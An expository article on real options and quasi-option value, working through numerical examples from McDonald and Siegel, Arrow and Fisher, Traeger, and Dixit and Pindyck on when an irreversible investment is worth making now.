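# Real options and quasi-option value: when to commit, when to wait, and whether to accumulate first and decide later

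## What are irreversibility, learning and the value of waiting?

Real options and quasi-option value are related economic ideas about decisions that are hard to reverse. If a person will know more later, waiting to make such a decision has a value of its own, because they can still use what they learn. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits that value. Environmental economists developed quasi-option value in the 1970s to measure it, mostly for decisions about wilderness. Economists of finance and investment developed real options analysis to measure it for factories, mines and patents.

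McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, imagine a government deciding whether to dig a canal through Everglades National Park. The usual advice is to dig if the benefits exceed the cost of construction plus the loss of the park as a place for recreation. McDonald and Siegel object that the government can still build later if it waits, but cannot restore the ecology once it has built. They conclude that the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before construction starts.

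### The usual sum, and what it leaves out

Money due later is worth less than money in hand, because money in hand can earn interest. At 10 per cent, 100 today grows to 110 in a year, so 110 due in a year is worth 100 today. Turning later sums into today's equivalents in this way is called discounting. A sum due in $t$ years has a present value of that sum divided by $(1+r)^t$, where $r$ is the interest rate, and a payment that recurs every year for ever is worth the yearly amount divided by $r$. Where the outcome is uncertain, economists take the expected value: they multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The two steps together give the net present value (NPV) of a project with benefits $B_t$ and costs $C_t$:

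$$\text{NPV}=\sum_t \frac{E[B_t-C_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

The NPV rule is to go ahead if this number is above zero.

Suppose a firm can build a plant for 100. The plant will earn either 16 or 6 a year for ever, with equal probability, depending on whether a trade treaty passes. The firm will find out which within the year, whether or not it has built the plant. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the plant is worth 160 in the good case and 60 in the bad one, or 110 on average. The NPV is 10, so the NPV rule favours building.

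The arithmetic is right, but 10 is the gain from building now compared with never building, and the firm can also wait a year. If the treaty passes, it pays 100 for a plant worth 160; if the treaty fails, it builds nothing. An even chance of gaining 60 is worth 30 a year from now, or 27.3 today. Waiting therefore beats building now by 17.3, even though the firm gives up a year's earnings. People commonly apply the NPV rule as if the firm had to build now or never.

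An analyst can correct this while still using expected values. McDonald and Siegel describe the correct calculation as a comparison between two mutually exclusive choices, investing today and keeping the right to invest at any later date. The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD's cost-benefit manual for governments makes the same point. The decision-maker in these models counts delay among her options but has no special preference for caution.

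The gain from waiting comes from information, which economists have a general way to price. Suppose someone could tell the firm today how the treaty vote will go. The firm would then build only in the good case, raising its expected gain from 10 to 30, so it should pay up to 20 for the tip. That 20 is the value of information, the rise in expected payoff from choosing after the news instead of before it. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, sets this out for a general model of resource use and proves that better information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who chooses well. But information can easily be worth nothing. If the plant were worth either 160 or 105, for example, the firm would build it whatever the news, so it should pay nothing for the tip.

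If the firm waits, it gets the same tip a year later. The delay costs it 2.7, the difference in value between 30 now and 30 in a year, and 20 less 2.7 is the 17.3 found above. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this comparison into a rule that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting.

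### Four conditions

Waiting has this kind of value when the payoff is uncertain, information will arrive, the chooser can delay, and the step is hard to undo. If any one of these conditions didn't hold for the plant, there would be no such reason to wait.

Without uncertainty, the plant earns 11 a year. Building now gains 10, and building next year gains the same 10 a year later, which is worth 9.1 today. But if builders will cut their price to 90 next year, waiting gains 20, worth 18.2 today, although nobody has learned anything. Economists distinguish this as simple option value, the value of still being able to act later when no new information will arrive. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, makes the same distinction, arguing that delay can beat acting now only if the chooser expects to decide with better information or expects the action itself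 to become more worthwhile.

In the next case, the uncertainty remains but waiting teaches the firm nothing, because the treaty is irrelevant and only a firm that runs a plant can find out what plants earn. After a year of waiting, the firm faces the same gamble as today, again worth 9.1. The OECD chapter states that there is nothing to gain by delay where nothing can resolve the ignorance. So great uncertainty alone is a poor argument for delay, and anyone who recommends waiting also has to explain what will be known later, and how.

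If the building permit lapses tonight, the firm is choosing between 10 and nothing, so the plain NPV rule is correct. Intermediate cases are common. If the permit might survive the year, waiting is worth 27.3 times the probability that it does, so the firm should build now if that probability is below about 37 per cent.

Lastly, suppose the investment is fully reversible, so that after a year the firm can hand the plant back for the whole 100. If it builds today and the treaty fails, it collects 6 in earnings and recovers its 100, so it loses only 3.6 in today's money. Its expected gain from building today is 28.2, slightly more than the 27.3 from waiting. McDonald and Siegel make the general point that waiting would have no value if the firm could always recover the investment cost for certain.

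### Sunk costs and degrees of irreversibility

Few real investments can be fully reversed. A sunk cost is an outlay that no later decision can recover, and costs are usually sunk because the asset has only one use. The OECD chapter gives fishing fleets as an example, and a petrochemical plant is another. Its owner could sell it to another chemical company, but the news that makes the owner want to sell will also have reached the buyer and lowered what the buyer will pay.

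The owner would still get something, which makes the investment partly irreversible. If the firm in the example can resell for 70, its expected gain from building now rises from 10 to 14.5, still far below the value of waiting. The firm would have to recover 98 of its 100 for building now to be as good as waiting. That figure depends on the numbers chosen here, which give the firm only a thin margin in its first year (expected earnings of 11 against 10 of interest). But it shows that irreversibility can change a decision even when it is far from total.

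The prospect of a sunk cost is a reason to hesitate before entering an industry, and also before leaving it. A firm that leaves must pay the cost of entry again if it wants to return, so staying through losses preserves the option of operating profitably later. O'Brien and Folta (2009) argue that the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs, because no choice can alter money already spent, overlooks this option.

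Degrees of irreversibility are harder to price outside business. The OECD chapter notes that farmland cleared from primary forest may eventually grow back into a secondary forest that looks much the same but differs ecologically. Graham-Tomasi defines flexibility and irreversibility broadly enough to cover both forests and factories. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, the chooser can reach more positions from it. A position is perfectly irreversible if nothing the chooser does can change where the system goes next.

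The irreversible step is not always obvious. Resources spent on controlling greenhouse gases cannot be recovered, and the OECD authors note that some people therefore want to wait for better science. But the warming that builds up in the meantime is also irreversible.

### Calls, puts and real options

The investment side of the subject uses terms from financial markets. A call option on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, up to a set date. Suppose a share trades at 50 and a call on it has an exercise price of 50. If the share rises to 70, the call is worth 20, because the holder can buy the share at 50. If the share falls to 30, she lets the call lapse and loses only what she paid for it. If the share could instead go to 90 or 10, the call would be worth 40 in the good case, and she would lose no more than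 before in the bad case. Greater uncertainty about the share price therefore makes the call more valuable. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, which protects its holder against a fall.

A real option is a similar right over a real investment, namely the right to make, expand, delay or abandon it. Luehrman (1998), in *Investment Opportunities as Real Options*, shows managers how to map a real option onto a financial one. A firm considering a project has the right, but not the obligation, to acquire operating assets, so the project is a call option whose exercise price is the outlay. The option to resell a plant for 70 is a put, and in the example it adds 4.5 to the value of building now.

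The likeness is exact in at least one case. McDonald and Siegel found that their simplest problem has the same form as pricing a never-expiring call on a dividend-paying share. The holder of the call misses the dividends, which go to the share's owner, much as a waiting firm misses the plant's earnings. McDonald and Siegel also warned that the two models respond differently when the inputs change, because it isn't always sensible to hold the same things fixed for a project as for a share.

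### An older "option value"

Environmental economics uses "option value" in a second sense, which regularly confuses readers. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that society may do well to subsidise some goods that private firms cannot supply at a profit. Part of the argument concerned whether people who might want such a good one day would pay for the assurance that it will still be there.

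Suppose a woman has an even chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and a visit would be worth 40 to her beyond what it costs. Her expected benefit is 20. If she would pay up to 23 now for guaranteed access, whether or not she ends up visiting, then 23 is her option price, and the extra 3 is option value in Weisbrod's sense. This premium for assurance depends on her attitude to risk. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she judges gambles only by their expected value, she would pay up to 20 and the premium is zero.

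The premium can be negative. If the woman would visit only in years when she is well paid, a fixed fee also takes money from her in lean years, when she needs it more, so she may offer less than 20. Reiling and Anderson, in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the dispute over the premium's sign from Cicchetti and Freeman's proof that it is positive to Schmalensee's challenge. Graham-Tomasi, in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, reports general agreement that it can be positive or negative when preferences are uncertain. According to the textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value*, most economists now regard the option price as the correct measure of what people would pay under uncertainty, though in practice analysts nearly always compute the expected benefit.

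Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to use later information, given that nobody takes the irreversible step now. It differs from Weisbrod's premium, which requires no learning, and it arises even when the chooser is risk-neutral. The firm with the plant cared only about expected values, and waiting was still worth more to it than building.

### Two lines of work

Environmental research on the subject began with two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which studied whether to develop a wilderness of unknown value, and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, later showed that their measure of option value is distinct from the value of information, which is its upper limit when the choice is between full development and none. In finance,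 Stewart Myers described a firm's future investment opportunities as options in 1977, and McDonald and Siegel (1986) gave a formula for the value of the option to invest. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this work together in their 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, where they stress that the cost of an investment includes the option the firm gives up by making it. The environmental and finance researchers long used similar terms for different measures, which Traeger (2013) compared in *What's the Option?*.

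### Acting for people whose wishes are not yet known

The firm in the example knows that it wants money and is unsure only how much the plant will earn. An agent who acts for other people, its principals, may be unsure what ends to pursue. For example, a trustee might look after an estate for children too young to say what they will care about. She can sell the timber of an old wood and put the proceeds in a fund that grows quickly, or she can leave the wood standing and earn very little. Money is a flexible resource because someone can decide later how to use it, and the larger fund will help the children buy most of what they might want. But if they turn out to want the old wood, money can't replace it in their lifetimes.

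So the trustee can prepare for wishes she does not know by building up resources fast or by keeping options open, but the two conflict. How should an agent trade one off against the other when it is unsure of its principals' final values (what they would want for its own sake, after learning and reflection)? And does the theory of waiting support accumulating first and deciding later?

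## What is it worth to leave a choice open until more is known?

Arrow and Fisher asked this about a tract of wild land. A public authority can develop the land now, develop it later or leave it wild. It knows what development would bring in the first of two periods, but not what the wild land will be worth in the second, because a plant that grows there might prove useful in medicine. Researchers will find out between the two periods, but their findings will come too late if the authority has already cleared the land.

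With the canal through the Everglades, only one of the two choices can be reversed. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives the geysers of Yellowstone National Park as another example. A later legislature can repeal a law that protects the geysers, but it cannot restart them if a power company draws on the underground heat until they stop.

Arrow and Fisher proved that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for delaying development. Suppose two authorities have the same beliefs about the land, but one expects research results in time to use them and the other expects to learn nothing. If the first should develop a tract at once, so should the second. But there are also tracts that the second should develop at once and the first should leave alone for now.

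Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a parallel result while considering a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that even a risk-neutral planner will take the irreversible step too often if they replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. Economists now use the name for the claim that a decision-maker who expects better information later should take less of an irreversible action today.

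Arrow and Fisher's proof relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the authority receives the same information however much land it develops. The second is that benefits are proportional to the share of the land developed, so the authority develops either the whole tract or none of it.

### Taking the value of waiting apart

Traeger gives the clearest notation for the model. Write 0 for leaving the land wild in a period and 1 for developing it. Let $u_1$ be the benefit in the first period and $u_2$ the benefit in the second, already discounted to today. The second-period benefit depends on both choices and on $\theta$, the unknown fact about the land. Development is permanent, so an authority that develops at once has nothing left to decide, and its expected benefit is

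$$V(1)=u_1(1)+E[u_2(1,1,\theta)]$$

The value of leaving the land wild is harder to pin down, because it depends on what the authority can do next. Traeger defines it in three ways:

$$V^l(0)=u_1(0)+E\big[\max\{u_2(0,0,\theta),\,u_2(0,1,\theta)\}\big]$$

$$V^p(0)=u_1(0)+\max\big\{E[u_2(0,0,\theta)],\,E[u_2(0,1,\theta)]\big\}$$

$$V^n(0)=u_1(0)+E[u_2(0,0,\theta)]$$

The letter $l$ stands for learning, where the authority sees $\theta$ before picking the better action, so the maximum is inside the expectation. The letter $p$ stands for postponement, where the authority can still develop in the second period but must choose based on what it knows today, so it averages over the possibilities before it picks. The letter $n$ stands for never, where land left wild today cannot be developed later.

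The net present value of development compares acting now with never acting, so $\text{NPV}=V(1)-V^n(0)$. The steps between the three values of leaving the land wild are quasi-option value (QOV), which learning adds, and simple option value (SOV), which the bare chance to develop later adds:

$$\text{QOV}=V^l(0)-V^p(0)\qquad\qquad \text{SOV}=V^p(0)-V^n(0)$$

The decision rule takes one line of algebra. Developing now is best when $V(1)$ exceeds $V^l(0)$. Subtract $V^n(0)$ from both sides, and the left side becomes the NPV while the right side becomes the sum of the two steps. So the authority should act now only if

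$$\text{NPV}>\text{QOV}+\text{SOV}$$

Traeger's rule also applies to a firm deciding whether to sink money into a plant. The plant that depended on a trade treaty had an NPV of 10, and waiting a year was worth 27.3. Of that, 9.1 is simple option value and 18.2 is quasi-option value.

The split matters because an analyst can forget either that the project will still be available next year or that people will know more by then. Quasi-option value corrects only the second mistake. An NPV above the quasi-option value is therefore necessary for acting now but not sufficient, because simple option value can still make waiting the better choice.

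### A worked example

In Traeger's second example, a project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. The decision-maker learns which before the second period. Doing nothing yields zero. Waiting moves both the cost and the payoff to the second period, and each unit in that period is worth only $b$ today. The discount factor $b$ is below 1 and shrinks as the second period moves further off.

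Acting now costs 1 for an expected payoff of 2, so the NPV is 1. Someone who postpones and learns nothing faces the same gamble later, which is worth $b$ today, the simple option value. If they learn the outcome before deciding, they pay the cost only in the good case, for a gain of 3 half the time, which is worth $1.5b$ today. Learning therefore adds $0.5b$, the quasi-option value.

Waiting therefore wins when $1.5b$ exceeds 1, or when $b$ is above 2/3.

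| Discount factor $b$ | NPV of acting now | SOV | QOV | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.35 | wait |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | act now |

The interest rate determines how many years these factors represent. At 5 per cent a year, $b$ is 0.9 if the news is about two years away and 0.5 if it is about fourteen years away. It reaches the break-even point of 2/3 when the news is a little over eight years away. The project and the uncertainty are the same in each case, so the decision changes only because of when the news arrives.

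At 0.9, each of the two mistakes is enough to produce the wrong choice. A decision-maker who compares now with never sees a gain of 1 and goes ahead. So does one who knows that she can postpone but does not expect to learn anything, because 1 now beats 0.90 later. Only when she counts the 0.45 from learning does waiting come out ahead, by 0.35. (That margin is what the Dixit-Pindyck option value measures here.)

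Waiting delays the whole project by one period, so the simple option value is $b$ times the NPV. Waiting is therefore better when the quasi-option value exceeds the cost of delay, which is $(1-b)$ times the NPV. When $b$ is 0.9, the cost of delay is 0.10 and the quasi-option value is 0.45; when $b$ is 0.5, they are 0.50 and 0.25. Bernanke turned this comparison into a rule for firms.

A decision-maker who postponed and learned nothing would still go ahead in the second period, because the gamble is favourable. News therefore changes her decision only in the bad case, where it saves her a loss of 1, and this is where the $0.5b$ comes from. The value of learning doesn't depend on the size of the good payoff. If that payoff were 40 instead of 4, learning would still be worth $0.5b$, but the cost of delay would be far larger.

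When Traeger lowers the good payoff to 1.5, the NPV falls to −0.25. An uninformed decision-maker would now drop the project permanently, so the news matters only in the good case, where it lets her collect a gain of 0.5 she would otherwise miss. The quasi-option value is $0.25b$. It doesn't affect what she should do today, because she would already hold off under the plain NPV rule.

### Why quasi-option value is never negative

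An informed decision-maker can always ignore the news and do what she would have done without it. Whatever $\theta$ turns out to be, then, she does at least as well as her uninformed self, and so she does at least as well on average. In symbols, for any two uncertain payoffs $X$ and $Y$,

$$E[\max\{X,Y\}]\ \ge\ \max\{E[X],E[Y]\}$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989) use in *Option Value* to prove the point. The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every possible value of $\theta$.

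Arrow and Fisher's result about the wild land follows directly. Learning can raise the value of leaving the land wild, but it can't change the value of developing it now, because development leaves no later choice that new information could improve. The prospect of learning can therefore turn a decision to develop into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the argument holds whether benefits are measured in money or in welfare.

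Quasi-option value can be positive even when the best choice is to act now, as in the table when $b$ is 0.5 and quasi-option value is 0.25. The economist A. M. Freeman disputed in 1984 that quasi-option value had to be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, traced the disagreement to a confusion between quasi-option value and the net advantage of preserving.

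Suppose, in a case with the same structure as Freeman's, that development brings 3 in the first period and then, with equal probability, either a gain of 10 or a loss of 4 in the second. Wild land yields nothing. Developing now is worth 6 on average. Postponing is worth 3 without learning and 5 with learning, because the authority can then avoid the loss of 4. The quasi-option value is the difference between those two figures, 2, but developing now is still worth 1 more than waiting. The authority should therefore develop now, even though it cannot undo the step and would have learned something useful by waiting. Arrow and Fisher allowed for this in 1974, when they wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action and that one then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual.

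### How it relates to the value of information

Some economists equated quasi-option value with the value of information until Hanemann distinguished them. Quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, because it is the value of learning given that the land is still wild. The unconditional value is what the prospect of learning adds to the whole decision when the authority is free to choose either action at the start.

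In the all-or-nothing case, the unconditional value can equal quasi-option value but can't exceed it. It is a floor, although Hanemann's summary, in which option value is "bounded by" the value of information, is easy to read as describing a ceiling. Fisher and Hanemann prove the relation by going through the possible decisions:

- If the authority would leave the land wild with or without the prospect of news, the two values are equal. This is the case of the project with a good payoff of 1.5.
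- If it would develop now either way, the prospect of news adds nothing to the decision, so its unconditional value is zero. Quasi-option value may still be positive, as it is when $b$ is 0.5.
- If the prospect of news changes the decision from developing to waiting, the unconditional value is $V^l(0)-V(1)$. That can't be larger than $V^l(0)-V^p(0)$, because an authority that would have developed without news must value $V(1)$ at least as highly as $V^p(0)$. When $b$ is 0.9, the two figures are 0.35 and 0.45.

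A switch from waiting to developing would make a fourth case, but the argument about the wild land has already ruled it out.

A tip received today can be worth more than quasi-option value. For the firm with the treaty-dependent plant, the tip was worth more (20 compared with 18.2) because the firm did not have to wait.

### Land that can be developed in part

Real authorities can develop part of a valley, such as a third. Fisher and Krutilla report Hanemann's finding that when authorities can choose any share, and benefits don't rise in a straight line with the share developed, the prospect of learning no longer guarantees less development in the first period.

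How much land to develop depends on the value of keeping one more hectare wild, but new information can raise the total value of keeping land wild without raising the value of that additional hectare.

Fisher and Krutilla describe a special case in which the original result still holds. The tract is divided into parcels, ranked by how well they suit development. Each parcel has its own straight-line benefits, which do not depend on what happens to the others. The authority can then go through the parcels in order and decide whether to develop each one now. The all-or-nothing result holds for every parcel, so the authority that expects to learn stops at the same parcel as the other authority or at an earlier one, and therefore never develops a larger share of the tract.

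Fisher and Krutilla think it plausible to divide a large and varied area in this way, but they are less confident that the parcels are independent. Their doubt seems right, because an animal that needs a wide unbroken range may die out if developers take every second parcel, and the parcels left wild would then be worth less.

Partial development also creates a difference between two definitions of quasi-option value that otherwise give the same number. Arrow and Fisher first presented quasi-option value as a correction to the choices of someone who ignores learning and so compares $V^p(0)$ with $V(1)$. A subsidy for preservation, or a tax on development, equal to $V^l(0)-V^p(0)$ would make her choose correctly. In the example with $b$ at 0.9, a subsidy of 0.45 raises the value she puts on waiting from 0.90 to 1.35, so she waits. With $b$ at 0.5, a subsidy of 0.25 raises it only to 0.75,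 so she still develops, which is the correct choice.

In an all-or-nothing choice, the correct subsidy equals the value of learning after preservation. With partial development, the correct tax is a charge per hectare that depends on how much learning adds to the value of the last hectare kept, whereas the value of learning is a total for the whole tract. Graham-Tomasi prefers to reserve the name quasi-option value for the tax, because the tax is what matters for deciding how much to develop.

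### Putting numbers on a wild plant

Fisher and Hanemann applied the calculation to a case they describe as partly realistic and partly hypothetical. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year. In the 1970s, a search in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico, turned up a wild relative that grows back by itself. If breeders could cross the two, farmers would save on seed and ploughing. Fisher and Krutilla had put the possible saving in the United States at around \$4 billion a year, based on costs of about \$150 a hectare on 28 million hectares. They warned that the new corn might yield less and need more herbicide.

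The hypothetical decision is whether to develop the tract where the plant grows. Fisher and Hanemann start from simplified supply and demand curves for American corn, in which farmers supply nothing at a price below about \$1.97 a bushel. In the best case, the new corn lowers that price to \$1.25, and consumers and producers together gain \$6.82 billion a year. The chance of any gain is one in four. They suppose that developing the tract could bring up to \$7 billion a year, with a 90 per cent chance of some gain and a 10 per cent chance of a loss.

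On these assumptions, the expected future benefit is \$0.763 billion from preserving the tract and \$3.111 billion from developing it. A planner who ignored learning would expect to develop in the second period in any case, so she would develop immediately if that brought even slightly more benefit in the first period than preservation.

The quasi-option value is \$0.328 billion, so a planner who expects to learn more should wait unless the first-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. Learning can therefore matter even when one use is expected to be four times as good as the other. About nine-tenths of the value comes from the one case in four in which the wild plant proves useful and its benefits may exceed those of development. The rest comes from cases in which the plant is useless but development would have lost money.

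None of this is an estimate of what the tract was actually worth. Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", since the plant had already been found, and they suggest treating the figure as one for 1976, the year before the discovery. They set the upper limit on the return from development only to match the scale of the benefits from preservation, and \$7 billion a year would be extraordinary for a remote mountainside. An authority with a real tract would have to survey its species and guess the odds that any of them would prove valuable. As late as 1993, Graham-Tomasi wrote that few researchers had tried to measure quasi-option value in practice.

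Fisher and Hanemann also suggest a less direct method. Economists often value natural places by asking people in surveys what they would pay for them. Here they would ask the planner what she would pay for information about future benefits, if it were to arrive before her second decision and she had not yet developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann concede that the question is complicated, though it is meant for an expert and not for the general public. The answer may also depend on whether the planner is asked for the most she would pay to get the information or the least she would accept to go without it. These amounts can differ unless she considers money a perfect substitute for the information.

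### A correction to the sum

In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a product of the analysis, so nobody can estimate it separately and then feed it in. To find it, an analyst has to work out what the authority would do after each possible piece of news, and by then she already has the full value of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann therefore reject treating it as one more benefit of wilderness, to be listed beside recreation and what people would pay just to know that the place exists.

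The concept is useful because analysts commonly skip this step. They replace each uncertain benefit with its expected value and compare the totals, which gives them $V^p(0)$ or $V^n(0)$ when they need $V^l(0)$. Quasi-option value is the amount they must add to $V^p(0)$ to get $V^l(0)$. An analyst who started from $V^n(0)$ also has to add the simple option value.

If the value of waiting already includes the gain from learning, an analyst who adds quasi-option value to it counts that gain twice. In Traeger's project with a discount factor of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.90, made up of 0.60 in simple option value and 0.30 from learning. Acting now is worth 1, so she should act. If she adds another 0.30 for keeping the option open, she values waiting at 1.20 and wrongly postpones the project.

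## How good must an irreversible investment be before it is worth making now?

Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example is a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. It costs 1,600 to build, and it has no running costs and no other use. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

The expected price is 200 in every year. If the firm builds now, it sells one widget at once, and its later sales have an expected present value of 200/0.1, or 2,000. Its NPV is

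$$-1{,}600+200+\frac{200}{0.1}=600$$

If the firm waits a year, it sees the price first. At 300, it pays 1,600 for a factory worth 300 + 300/0.1, or 3,300, and gains 1,700. At 100, the factory would be worth only 1,100, so the firm builds nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

$$\frac{0.5\times 1{,}700+0.5\times 0}{1.1}\approx 773$$

The firm should wait, because building now is worth 173 less than waiting. *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides, expresses the benefit of being able to wait in terms of the building cost. A firm that can build either this year or next for 1,980 is as well off as one that can build only now, for 1,600.

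Building now is better than waiting only if the factory costs less than about 1,283. Since the factory is worth 2,200, its value must be at least 1.71 times its cost for building now to be better. Under the NPV rule, the firm would build at any cost below 2,200.

The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on the firm disliking risk. The firm could sell a futures contract, an agreement to deliver goods later at a price fixed now, for 11 widgets at 200 each. If the price rises, the firm loses 1,100 on the contract and owns a factory worth 3,300. If the price falls, it gains 1,100 and owns a factory worth 1,100. It has 2,200 either way, so the contract removes all the risk. But building now is still worth 600, and waiting is still worth 773.

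### When the news never stops

The widget firm learns everything within a year, whereas in McDonald and Siegel's model, news arrives continuously and the uncertainty never ends. The firm can pay a fixed cost $I$ at any time to receive a project worth $V$, the present value of its future earnings. The firm always knows the current value of $V$ but not how it will change.

McDonald and Siegel assume that $V$ follows geometric Brownian motion:

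$$\frac{dV}{V}=\alpha\,dt+s\,dz$$

In each short interval $dt$, the value changes by a percentage that combines a steady trend, at a rate of $\alpha$ a year, with a random shock, $dz$. The shocks average zero and don't depend on earlier ones, and the volatility $s$ sets their size. At a volatility of 20 per cent, a typical random movement is about 20 per cent over one year but only about 40 per cent over four, because the shocks partly cancel out. The value can fall close to zero but never below it.

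The firm's best policy is to wait until $V$ reaches an investment threshold, $V^*$, and then invest. To find the threshold, McDonald and Siegel first suppose that the firm picks an arbitrary one, $C$. When $V$ first reaches $C$, the firm gains $C-I$. That moment may be far off, or may never come, so the firm has to discount the gain. The discount works out at $(V/C)^b$, where $b$ is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate and on how $V$ moves. (It is not the discount factor $b$ of Traeger's example.) The opportunity is therefore worth

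$$(C-I)\left(\frac{V}{C}\right)^b$$

A higher $C$ gives a larger gain but makes the firm wait longer for it. The product is largest at

$$V^*=I\times\frac{b}{b-1}$$

In the notation that Dixit and Pindyck made standard, $r$ is the interest rate, $d$ is the payout that the firm loses by waiting, as a yearly share of the project's value, and

$$b=\frac12-\frac{r-d}{s^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{r-d}{s^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2r}{s^2}}$$

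Suppose the project costs 100, $r$ and $d$ are both 4 per cent, and $s$ is 20 per cent. Then $b$ is 2 and the threshold is 200. While $V$ is below 200, the opportunity is worth $V^2/400$.

| Project value $V$ | Gain from investing now | Value of keeping the option |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 150 | 50 | 56.25 |
| 180 | 80 | 81 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |

The project in the first row would only just break even today, yet the right to undertake it is worth a quarter of the project's cost.

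The last row illustrates value matching. At the threshold, the option must be worth exactly what the firm gains by investing, here 100. Thresholds that are too low or too high can also satisfy this condition, so economists add a second one, called smooth pasting. As $V$ approaches the threshold, the option's value must rise at the same rate as the gain from investing. At the threshold in this example, both rise by 1 for each extra 1 of project value.

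To see why the slopes must match, suppose the firm had chosen a threshold of 150. Just below 150, the option would lose only about 0.67 for each 1 that $V$ fell. A firm that reached 150 and waited a moment would gain 1 if $V$ rose by 1 and lose about 0.67 if it fell by 1. Waiting would be a favourable gamble, so 150 is too low. A threshold of 250 is too high, because when $V$ is 240 the firm could gain 140 by investing, but the option is worth only about 138 if the firm waits for 250.

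In the table, a firm that invests at 180 instead of waiting for the threshold of 200 gives up only 1, whereas one that invests at 110 gives up about 20. Finding the exact threshold therefore matters less than recognizing that it is well above the plain NPV rule's threshold of 100.

### What raises and lowers the threshold

The next table gives $V^*/I$, the minimum ratio of value to cost at which a project is worth investing in now, at an interest rate of 4 per cent.

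| Volatility $s$ | Payout lost by waiting $d$ = 4% | $d$ = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.28 |

McDonald and Siegel found that a project must be worth twice its cost to justify investing now whenever its value has no trend and the variance, $s^2$, equals the interest rate. They called such inputs "surprisingly reasonable" and reported a volatility of 20 per cent for the stock market as a whole.

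Some firms that wait for the threshold will never invest. If a project starts out worth exactly what it costs and its value has no trend, there is only a 50% chance that its value will ever double.

The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on $d$. The owner of a project gains from its earnings and from any growth in its value. A firm that waits still benefits from the growth, because its option becomes more valuable, but it misses the earnings, so $d$ measures what it loses by waiting. If investors are risk-neutral, the two gains together must equal the interest rate, so $d$ equals $r-\alpha$. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a $d$ of 8 per cent therefore means the project's value falls by an average of 4 per cent a year while the firm waits.

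McDonald and Siegel's example of such a project is in a competitive industry, where profits tend to shrink as other firms enter after a lag. When they assumed the project's value falls by 25 per cent a year on average, with an interest rate of 2 per cent and a volatility of about 14 per cent, the threshold was only 1.04 times the cost. A high $d$ therefore leaves little reason to delay. If $d$ is zero, the firm loses nothing by waiting and never invests, just as the holder of a never-expiring call on a share that pays no dividends never exercises it.

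A low $d$ can produce a high threshold for reasons unrelated to learning. At a $d$ of 2 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, the threshold is 3.41 times the cost. Without uncertainty it would still be twice the cost, because the project's value would grow by 2 per cent a year while the firm earned 4 per cent on the money it had not yet invested. This is simple option value in continuous form. When $r$ and $d$ are equal, the value has no trend, so the whole gap between $V^*$ and $I$ comes from uncertainty.

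A higher interest rate can lower or raise the threshold, depending on whether $d$ rises too. The threshold of 2.00 assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent. If the rate rises to 8 per cent and the project's value still has no trend, $d$ must also rise to 8 per cent, and the threshold falls to 1.64 because a future gain is now worth less. If $d$ stays at 4 per cent, the value must be growing by 4 per cent a year, and the threshold rises to 2.78. Analysts who price share options usually hold the dividend rate fixed, as in the second calculation. McDonald and Siegel thought it more natural to hold the growth rate fixed for a real project.

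They also allowed for an opportunity that might suddenly become worthless, for instance because a competitor brings out a better product. In their model, this risk has the same effect as adding its yearly probability to the interest rate. A 4 per cent chance each year that the project's value drops to zero therefore also lowers the threshold from 2.00 to 1.64.

If the cost varies too, the firm should compare the ratio of value to cost with the threshold, not the difference. Otherwise it could reach the threshold just by planning a larger version of the same project. The value of waiting then depends on how much the ratio varies. For the canal through the Everglades, the cost includes the park's value for recreation, which may also change. If that value and the canal's benefits rose and fell together, their movements would partly cancel out in the ratio, and there would be less reason to wait.

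Higher volatility doesn't always make an option more valuable. When McDonald and Siegel dropped the assumption that investors are risk-neutral, they found that a more volatile project can also have a higher required return, if its value moves with the wider market. For a given growth rate, a higher required return means a higher $d$. If volatility doubles from 20 to 40 per cent and $d$ rises from 4 to 8 per cent as a result, the threshold rises from 2.00 to 2.28. It would rise to 3.73 if $d$ stayed at 4 per cent. They also cite Brock, Rothschild and Stiglitz, who showed that greater variance can lower the option's value if the project's value is close to a floor from which it cannot recover.

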